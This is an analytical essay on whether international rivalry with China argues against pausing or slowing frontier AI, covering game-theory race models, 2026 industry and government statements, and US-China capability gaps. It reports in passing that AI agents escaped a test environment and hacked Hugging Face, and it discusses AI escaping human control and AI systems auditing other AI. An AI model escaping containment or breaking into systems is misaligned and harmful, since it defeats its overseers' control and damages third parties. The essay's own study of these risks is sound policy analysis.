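# Halting or Slowing AI Under International Rivalry, or Governing It With Guardrails and AI Auditors

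## The dispute and its terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Since at least 2023, some researchers and campaigners have proposed halting or slowing that work because they fear that AI systems could escape human control or help people mount cyberattacks and make biological weapons. A common reply is that China and Russia (and, in some versions, Iran and North Korea) would carry on regardless, so restraint at home would only give away the lead. Many who make this argument recommend instead that development continue, with guardrails on how companies build and release AI and with AI systems checking other AI systems.

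Much of this reply appeared in September 2026, when SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, collected security professionals' views on a proposed slowdown. They were sceptical because, they argued, any pause would need authoritarian countries such as Russia and China to comply. Several emphasised independent testing and hard limits on what AI systems can access. The hope that AI can police AI also has prominent supporters. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he expects well-directed AI systems to be "among our best tools for defending against AI" that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

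### Why the alternative does not follow

The reply contains two claims. The first is that a halt or slowdown cannot work because rivals will not take part, and the second is that guardrails and AI checks will work. Even conclusive proof of the first would not support the second.

A training cap forbids any company to train a model with more than a fixed amount of computing. A testing rule requires every company to have each new model tested for dangerous abilities before release. If the United States adopts both rules and China adopts neither, both bind inside the United States, but Chinese developers can still train models with more computing than the cap allows and release models that nobody has tested. Neither rule has any effect in China, for the same reason in both cases, which is that China has not adopted it.

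The reply sounds stronger than it is because it compares a cap that rivals would have to join with a testing rule that only domestic companies would have to obey. If both rules applied to the same parties, the remaining difference would be how much of their lead over foreign competitors companies would lose. A few weeks of testing would take away little of that lead, whereas a cap that lasts for years could eliminate it. For a country acting alone, that is a serious reason to prefer the testing rule. But the rule is worth having only if the tests catch dangerous models, which doesn't depend on China's intentions. If the tests caught very little, a cap would still be no easier to agree on with Beijing, and it is quite possible that neither rule would work.

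### Terms

In training, software produces a model by repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until the model's outputs improve on some measure. Running a model means using the finished parameters to answer a question or carry out a task. Both need compute, meaning chips, data centres and electricity. Developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it takes.

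Suppose the cap is 10²⁷ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, performs 10²⁰ operations a second and reaches the cap after 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. With 10,000 such chips, the same run would take more than three years. So in practice the cap limits the number of chips multiplied by the time they run. It does not restrict running models that already exist.

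A halt stops capability-increasing work above a stated level but leaves existing systems in use. A slowdown, which its advocates also call pacing, deliberately reduces the speed of frontier development without stopping it. The cap can do either. Regulators halt growth in the scale of training if they fix the cap at the size of the largest run so far, and slow that growth if they raise the cap on a schedule. For example, if the largest runs would otherwise grow fourfold each year and the cap doubles each year, a year's growth takes two years.

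A guardrail is a rule or technical safeguard on how companies build, test, release or use AI that still lets them keep developing it. The testing rule is one example. Another is giving an AI agent only the permissions its task needs, as Diana Kelley of Noma Security recommended to SC Media. An AI auditor is an AI system that tests, monitors or judges another AI system. In several of the 2026 proposals, however, the auditors and evaluators are people.

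Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps a rule, given that it may try to hide a breach. Enforcement means preventing, punishing or offsetting breaches. Both rules in the example depend on verification and enforcement. To verify the cap, inspectors must learn how many chips a developer has and how long it uses them for a single run. To verify the testing rule, they must learn whether the developer released the same model it submitted for testing, and whether the tests would have exposed any dangerous ability the model had. Under either rule, someone must also decide what happens to a developer who ignores it.

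### Unilateral, conditional and mutual restraint

Restraint is unilateral when one party holds back whatever the others do, conditional when a party holds back only as long as the others do the same, and mutual when the parties agree on limits for all of them. For example, an American government could impose the cap on its own companies whatever Chinese developers do, announce that the cap will lapse as soon as a Chinese developer exceeds it, or negotiate one cap for both countries.

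The objection that rivals will not stop is strongest against a long unilateral cap, since the rival gains whatever the other side gives up. It is weaker against a conditional cap, which already allows for the rival's refusal and limits the loss to what the rival gains before anyone notices and reacts. Against a mutual cap, the objection is a prediction that the rival will refuse to sign, or will sign and cheat. How serious that concern is depends on verification and enforcement.

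The objection is a good argument against unilateral restraint, but people often state it as if it defeated all three. In TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*, John Strand, the owner of the security firm Black Hills Information Security, argued that calls for a slowdown lack force because slowing down only works for those who believe "the other guy is going to slow down too". His argument also fairly describes conditional restraint, and his own comparison was with the nuclear arms race, in which competing nations did eventually start to talk about limits.

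Whether a restraint is mutual or unilateral also depends on who the parties are. If every American company accepted the same cap, the restraint would be mutual among those companies but still unilateral from China's perspective. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the rivalry among companies to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, although both would gain if they cooperated. A government can solve that problem among its own companies by law, but no such authority exists over both the United States and China.

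### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei was still basing his argument on what rivals would do. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's essay of the same name, the newsletter writer thezvi complained that Amodei affirmed a commitment to racing and said "flat out that others will go ahead regardless". By September Amodei was asking the industry to slow down.

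On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) reports that they asked the US government to support international work on the "technical and governance tools" needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. According to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), the signers wanted these tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. A few days later, Willison (2026) put the number of signatories at 1,324, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

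OpenAI supported the letter as a company. In its statement, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded more pressed in podcast remarks quoted by Axios, saying "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society has time to adapt.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei dropped his earlier conditional wording and wrote that the industry must slow down. His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement). His second was that the Hugging Face incident had persuaded him that a more capable group of agents, equally out of line with its developers' intentions, could do catastrophic damage. He wrote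 that he had seen little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed commitments by single companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian states as far as possible. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

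Other company heads answered within days. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*), and promised that OpenAI too would give independent evaluators employee-level access. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* is right to treat neither reply as an endorsement of the whole plan, since Musk named no policy and Altman committed to giving evaluators access, which does not by itself slow development. Google DeepMind also supported the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

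President Trump rejected the call on 14 September. According to TechRadar, he told reporters that the United States was leading China on AI and said, "I want to keep it that way". SC Media reported that he wrote on his social network that the only control or guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Trump thus treated the race with China as a reason to reject federal oversight as well as a slowdown. People who cite the race as a reason not to slow down usually support oversight instead, but his position shows that the first view does not require the second.

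The Chinese reaction is harder to interpret. According to TechRadar, Beijing labelled the calls for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". It quotes Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, as saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" will only disrupt global AI governance. Amodei's essay had also warned that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, and Guo may have been responding to that passage. The quoted words do not mention a mutual limit, so they are weak evidence that China would refuse one.

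### METR's measurement and the two rules

On 5 November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and takes no payment from the companies, supported Amodei's claim about speed. It had spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's conclusion that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would be no surprise. Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to the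 use of AI but called that figure uncertain.

The direction of this finding deserves more trust than its size. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the outset that Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Outsiders must therefore largely take METR's judgement on trust. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's own cautions, that the index covers tasks which are easy to check and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Either would make the acceleration look larger than it is. METR also acknowledged that the estimate could be too low if AI takes over more of the research. METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with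 Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

This makes both rules in the example look weaker. A cap on the size of training runs limits compute, but the recent acceleration came mostly from other sources. Although the cap would still remove one source of progress, developers who get more out of each operation could keep improving their models without exceeding it. The testing rule takes effect at release, so it would not have covered Anthropic's unreleased internal models, which were behind the acceleration, while they were helping to build their successors.

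NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* contrasts Anthropic's continued acceleration with its chief executive's calls for a slowdown. The two conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic had unilaterally promised in September to admit evaluators but had not promised to slow down alone.

### Combining restraint with guardrails

A government could adopt both the cap and the testing rule, raising the cap only after models at the current limit have passed their tests. The test results would then set the pace of development. Even on its own, the testing rule imposes some restraint if failing has consequences, since a developer whose model fails must keep it off the market until it passes.

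Most of the proposals of 2026 combine guardrails with limits on pace. Amodei's September plan includes embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with an employee's access. They are a guardrail, and he calls them the key step for verifying any commitment on pace. By his account, a White House accord in September had advocated similar steps. His November essay proposes a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, while the law would also pace development and cap its speed so that recursive self-improvement never becomes complete. The essay also calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason he gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He can make this argument and still ask for a slowdown because he thinks the United States can slow down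 without losing its lead, especially if it keeps advanced chips from China. How much it can slow down depends on the size of that lead. His other reasons for opposing a halt, that AI brings great benefits and that companies can build it safely, do not depend on rivalry with China.

By the end of November, American legislators were working on similar mixtures. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh 2026), a newsletter by an advocate of stricter rules, describes their proposals. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban recursive self-improvement outright, which is almost pure restraint. A bill by Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check models before release or broad internal use. Covering internal use would close much of the gap left by a rule that applies only at release. An expert report for Governor Gavin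 Newsom of California combines continuous oversight by licensed auditors with a state power to order a dangerous model shut down. As American measures, all of these, the tests as well as the ban, would bind a Chinese developer at most in what it offers in the United States.

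## The argument that rivals will not stop

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this argument on 8 September 2026: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The remark appears in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and in slightly different words in NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. His statement carries some weight because he also leads the US side in AI talks with China.

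Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A state that restrains itself alone loses its lead.
2. Its rivals will not restrain themselves in return.
3. If they promised to, nobody could check that they kept the promise.
4. Falling behind is worse than the danger of going on.

A state could stop alone if it could do so without losing its lead. It could stop together with its rivals if they would reciprocate and others could check that they did. It might even stop and accept falling behind, if that were the lesser evil.

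Different people supply different premises. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI*, an opinion piece of August 2026, states the first as "Unilateral disarmament does not work". Bessent's remark asserts the second. Muhammad Amir, a security researcher, combines it with the third in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, where he asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. The answer depends largely on how well outsiders can observe chips and data centres. Bessent also asserted the fourth at the same September event, saying "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*.

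### What a leader loses by holding back

If the leading country stops and its rival doesn't, the gap between them shrinks, so that part of the first premise is close to true by definition. But a country that is a year ahead and halts for three months is still nine months ahead if its rival keeps the same pace. It has lost part of its lead but has not fallen behind, and the fourth premise is only about falling behind.

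This slack was already part of the debate in 2023. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a debate among people worried about AI, describes a "surgical pause" in which the leader pauses just before AI becomes dangerous and uses its lead for safety research. If China were two years behind, the West could pause for just under two years and still finish first. But perhaps nobody will know when that moment has come or how long the lead is, so a prudent government would have to leave a wide margin for error.

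Even some advocates of racing count on having room to slow down. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should compete fiercely, partly so that it could "cash in" some of a healthy lead to get safety right. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he assumed Washington would want to use its lead this way. Bessent's remark strengthens their objection, because a government that can never pause can't use its lead to improve safety.

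The same lead may allow only a shorter halt in future. Rodriguez (2026), who presents a podcast on AI risk, points out that a company pausing for a month today falls about a month behind, but would fall several months behind a competitor whose AI systems did all its research. The same reasoning applies to states. If a rival's research ran three times as fast as before, a two-month halt would use up a six-month lead. A late unilateral halt would therefore lose more ground than an early one of the same length, which counts against the surgical pause.

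Copying narrows a lead further, but it also limits what a rival can gain from a halt. According to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*, Bessent told Congress that Chinese models "distill from the US models", meaning that developers train them on the American models' outputs, and he called this a polite word for stealing. A follower who copies can approach the leader's level quickly, but it needs its own research to get well past a leader who has halted. Bessent's remark suggests that Chinese progress depends on copying, and the more it does, the less an American halt would help China get ahead.

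### How competition changes the safety each side chooses

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of how much safety competitors choose when n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

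A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e) = se, so the gain is εse/μ. The cost is the added risk of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Setting gain equal to cost gives

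s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A higher μ raises it, because skill then matters more than risk-taking.

If every team knows every capability, the result depends on the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, again up to a maximum of 1. If it took more precautions, the runner-up would benefit from cutting its own to overtake. At e = 1 the leader uses exactly its lead for safety, as in the surgical pause, so a lead of 0.3 gives a safety level of 0.3 and leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At e = 0.5 the same lead gives a safety level of 0.6, because the runner-up is less willing to risk disaster to win.

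The formulas give the following probabilities of disaster when μ = 2. In the middle column, each team knows only its own capability.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

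In these examples, knowledge never makes the race safer. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close has a reason to hurry. The pattern has exceptions. When μ and e are both low, full information can be safer than private information, and when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, adding teams can reduce the risk. Still, if two rival states revealed their capabilities without also agreeing on limits, both could become less careful.

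The model also gives a safety argument against a long unilateral halt. If the leader stops until its rival is close behind, it has little lead left to use for safety work when it resumes. In the debate that Astral Codex Ten summarises, Nora Belrose predicted that the least cautious researchers would move to laboratories in countries that had not paused, that governments there would invest heavily to leap ahead, and that their progress would limit how long the pause could last. When it ended, companies might rush to use the better hardware that had accumulated during the pause.

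These are predictions, since nobody has tried such a halt, but they are plausible for one that lasts about as long as the lead. They are weaker objections to a short halt that researchers use for safety work, because in the model a lead is useful for that purpose. The model is also limited by its assumptions that the first team to finish wins everything and that the teams cannot make agreements. It describes what happens in a race but does not show that a race must happen.

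### Two games

Whether two rivals could agree depends on what each would do if it were confident that the other would hold back. There are four possible outcomes for each side. In a prisoner's dilemma, a side ranks them like this:

racing alone > both restraining > both racing > restraining alone.

Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. If the rival holds back, racing alone is better than mutual restraint, and if the rival races, racing too is better than being left behind. Both sides therefore race, and both end up worse off than if they had both held back.

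The stag hunt takes its name from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. The top two outcomes change places:

both restraining > racing alone > both racing > restraining alone.

Now each side wants to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is to restrain itself or to race.

Whether rivals face a prisoner's dilemma depends on how dangerous each side thinks it would be to win alone. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) illustrates the dilemma with values of 4, 3, 2 and 0, from best outcome to worst. Suppose a side that races alone gets 4 if it keeps control of its AI and 0 if it loses control, which happens with probability p. Racing alone is then worth 4(1 − p) on average, which is less than the 3 for mutual restraint if p is above 25%. A government that puts the risk at 10% would exploit a rival's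 restraint, but one that puts it at 40% would not, even if it trusted the rival no more than the first did. If losing control is worth −4 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 12.5%.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also arrive at a stag hunt, but for different reasons. They lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the first country to build very powerful AI might still be unable to dominate the others. They also raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 because cooperation has its own benefits. The second change is easier to dispute, since those benefits only arrive if the agreement works. Danger to the winner is enough to produce a stag hunt without raising the value of mutual restraint.

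However, both sides must see the danger. If only Washington does, Beijing is still in a prisoner's dilemma and will race. This is a good reason for American officials to open the talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face incident, as the Center for American Progress proposes. If the briefing made Chinese officials more worried about their own systems, they would find mutual restraint more attractive without any concession from Washington.

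Even in a stag hunt, a side that expects its rival to race should race. The final values in *Against racing to AGI* are 5 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for restraining alone. If the rival restrains itself with probability q, restraint is worth 5q and racing is worth 3q + (1 − q), so restraint is better when q is above one third. But if restraining alone is a disaster worth −5, q must be above three quarters. The more a government fears falling behind, the more assurance it needs that its rival will restrain itself. Bessent could accept that the game is a stag hunt and still refuse to pause if he was nearly certain that China would race. His case would then depend on a forecast, which evidence from China could change. In a prisoner's dilemma, such evidence would not be enough, and an agreement would need penalties that make cheating unprofitable.

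The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* argues that no assurance could ever be enough. Repeated dealings normally keep rivals honest because a cheat loses the benefits of future cooperation, but the first side to reach superintelligence might end those dealings for good. The post therefore recommends the option with the smallest worst-case regret. A side that pauses may end up permanently subordinate, while one caught cheating suffers only a limited penalty. One commenter replied that the cheat may lose control of its AI and lose everything too. This seriously weakens the argument, because the worst regret from racing is then no longer a limited penalty. The post's author conceded that the prize would then be a lottery but maintained that nobody could verify a pause.

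### Whether falling behind is worse

Bessent has described one side of this comparison in strong terms and played down the other. He told Axios that warnings about existential risk were exaggerated and unhelpful, according to Sada El-Balad's Arabic report of the interview, *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة"*. If he is right about that, the fourth premise follows easily.

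Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think both halves of the comparison are wrong. The winner of a race could lose control of its own AI, provoke a preventive war, or gradually hand over so many decisions to AI systems that people no longer govern themselves. The benefit of winning may also be smaller than it looks. AI far beyond today's might overwhelm a country that had only today's systems, yet give no decisive advantage over a rival one step behind. That rival might also steal the model.

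But if the rival really will race regardless, much of this danger comes anyway, so the case for restraint depends on how much danger a second racer adds. Suppose a country values its own safe success at 1, a catastrophe at 0 and the rival's safe success at v. Suppose also that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if both race, with equal chances of winning, and 15% if only the rival does. Racing is then worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5v) and restraint 0.85v, so restraint is better only if v is above about 0.89, which means the country is almost indifferent about who wins. If the chances of catastrophe were 60% and 20% instead, v would only have to exceed one third.

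So a person can think AI is very dangerous and still accept the fourth premise, as long as they also accept the second in its most rigid form. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race against an opponent who is certain to race, but they reject the claim that a rival is certain to race. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, all the danger comes from competition, because a team without rivals gains nothing by cutting its precautions. Real developers can be careless without competition, but if the model is even roughly right, a second racer adds a great deal of danger.

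The US government's conduct also fits poorly with Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Rendall and colleagues note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that took Bessent's claim literally would be unlikely to allow the sale of chips that could help China catch up.

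### Whether rivals would reciprocate

Rendall and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, think it is far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence. They don't see the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race, or any public behaviour in Beijing that suggests it is trying to get there first. Even if they are right, a country that is not racing may still refuse to limit an industry it considers vital. Victor Gao, the vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance" (quoted by NDTV Profit). He was not speaking for the government, but his words do not suggest that China would accept second place.

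The Center for American Progress is more hopeful. It points to a speech in which Xi Jinping called for AI to remain "always under human control", and to a post by the state broadcaster CCTV that proposed separating genuine security threats from technological competition. It also argues that the Communist Party has a selfish reason to talk, since an AI system out of control could threaten its rule. But the Center assumes Beijing expects such a system to come from an American laboratory, which would give Beijing more reason to want American restraint than its own. Amir also asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead, which a freeze at current levels would preserve.

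His evidence that China carries on is less persuasive. He writes that when Washington tightened its controls on advanced chips, Beijing did not stop, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei within a year. But China was responding to a rival that tried to hold it back while continuing its own development, so this is weak evidence of how China would respond to a limit on both countries.

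By November 2026 the two governments were cooperating on smaller matters. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said in a speech that month that they had agreed on a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue contained no commitment to slow development, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The second premise is therefore still a forecast of how Beijing would answer a serious offer.

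Each side's conduct can help make that forecast true. International relations scholars call the underlying problem the security dilemma. The steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, and they respond in kind, even if none of them wants to attack. Robert Jervis argued in his classic 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, that the problem is worst when attack has the advantage over defence and states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Frontier AI may meet both conditions. The same model can find software flaws for a defender to repair or an attacker to use, and Rendall and colleagues note that AI capabilities, unlike planes or missiles, are hard to count. Whether AI favours attackers overall is still in dispute.

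Bessent says America cannot pause because China might pull ahead, and Gao presents China's push for AI leadership as a way to prevent American dominance, so each could cite the other as proof. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe racing as a possible self-fulfilling prophecy, since a country that races persuades its opponent that racing is necessary and mutual restraint is hopeless.

A little experimental evidence supports this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development based partly on what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. People playing a simplified game are not governments, but the result suggests that extending the American lead could make China less careful.

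The security dilemma explains a race only between states that would settle for being safe. If Beijing wants superiority for its own sake, or simply wants the economic benefits, American restraint will not persuade it to slow down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum infer from incentives that an opponent is substantially less likely to race if one refrains, but they offer no case in which a country slowed its AI development and a rival followed. A conditional offer would test their claim with less sacrifice than a long unilateral halt.

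### China as a reason to avoid domestic rules

The argument is often applied to measures its premises don't cover. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, said soon after the September calls for a slowdown that Americans should not "use China as the bogeyman for not making progress on our own efforts" on safety. NDTV Profit also reports his view that regulation "shouldn't have to slow us down". If a rule doesn't slow development, the first premise does not apply to it, and China's actions are irrelevant. Suleyman probably underestimates the delay, since serious testing takes time and failing a test should add more. Still, having a rival does not by itself show that the delay is too long.

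Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, answered the companies by saying that any developer that believes its technology is unsafe "can just stop it". Bessent likewise told Axios that executives who want a slowdown should slow down themselves. But a company that stops alone loses ground to its competitors, just as a state does under the first premise. Rodriguez notes that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections.

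Kratsios and Bessent can avoid contradicting themselves if they care only about the national lead, which survives when one American company stops and the others carry on. But a voluntary stop does little about the danger if the other companies continue.

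## What China, Russia, Iran and North Korea can each do

Outside tests place only Chinese companies within about a year of the frontier, though American officials often group China with Russia, Iran and North Korea. A state's position in AI depends on three separate capacities. Training a frontier model requires a great many advanced chips running for months. Copying or stealing one requires access to its answers or its parameters. Using one requires only an account with the provider or, if the developer has published the parameters (open weights), enough chips to run the model.

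| State | Training a frontier model | Copying or stealing one | Using an available one |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Months behind, short of chips | Copies on a large scale, according to American companies | Yes, including its own open models |
| Russia | No leading model since 2023 | Extent unknown | Yes |
| Iran | No leading model since 2023 | Extent unknown | Yes |
| North Korea | No leading model since 2023 | Extent unknown | Yes |

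### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score. By that score, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have taken seven months on average to match a score an American model had already reached, with a range of four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, scored 144.6 in December 2025, give or take about three points. That was about the same as OpenAI's o4-mini, released seven and a half months earlier. The data end in December 2025.

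The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a narrower estimate of 4 to 7 months in July 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills and compares open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. The best open model at the time was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as American models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The gap was smaller than the 6 to 10 months seen for most of 2025, but UK AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the unusually large jumps that two American models made in April 2026.

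The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the American government, measured overall ability as well as hacking. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. CAISI also put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind, whereas UK AISI found it only five months behind on short hacking tasks.

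The performance gap between US and Chinese models looks smaller when an average includes more easy tests. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a school mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished test that requires a model to rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Some observers think the gap has almost closed, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, puts it at around 3 percent. That figure can be true of a set of tests even if Chinese models are many months behind.

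The Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, it trailed only the two newest American models in one widely used ranking, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. In the hacking tests in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), however, the best American models turned a known software flaw into full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

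By late November China's position in the ranking had also worsened. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports scores of 65 for the best American model and 47 for the best Chinese one, and a possible lag of up to nine months. Part of the change came from new tests on which Chinese models do worse. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues that the fear of China catching up persists even though the evidence no longer supports it. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian says that people mistake ambitions for achievements and that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

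A lag of roughly half a year fits most of these measurements. It may understate the American lead, because Epoch counts from public release and American companies often keep their best models internal for months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months for this, which is a personal estimate.

### Chips and export controls

China's main weakness is compute. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The difference is similar for individual training runs. Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative, are 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, about 33 times as much. The cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in the earlier example would have allowed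 Alibaba to use more than 60 times Qwen3-Max's estimated compute. A common cap at that level would restrict American companies long before Chinese ones, which should make it easier for Beijing to accept and harder for Washington.

China makes its own AI chips, but they are much slower than Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware gives 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second for Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT, against 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. On paper, the Nvidia chip is therefore 17 to 25 times as fast. It reads its memory only about five times as fast, and memory speed often matters more than computing speed when a finished model is answering questions. Huawei's chips are therefore more useful to China for using AI widely than for matching the largest American training runs.

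The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but the rules did not settle whether Chinese companies could rent them. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often use the same chip in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export.

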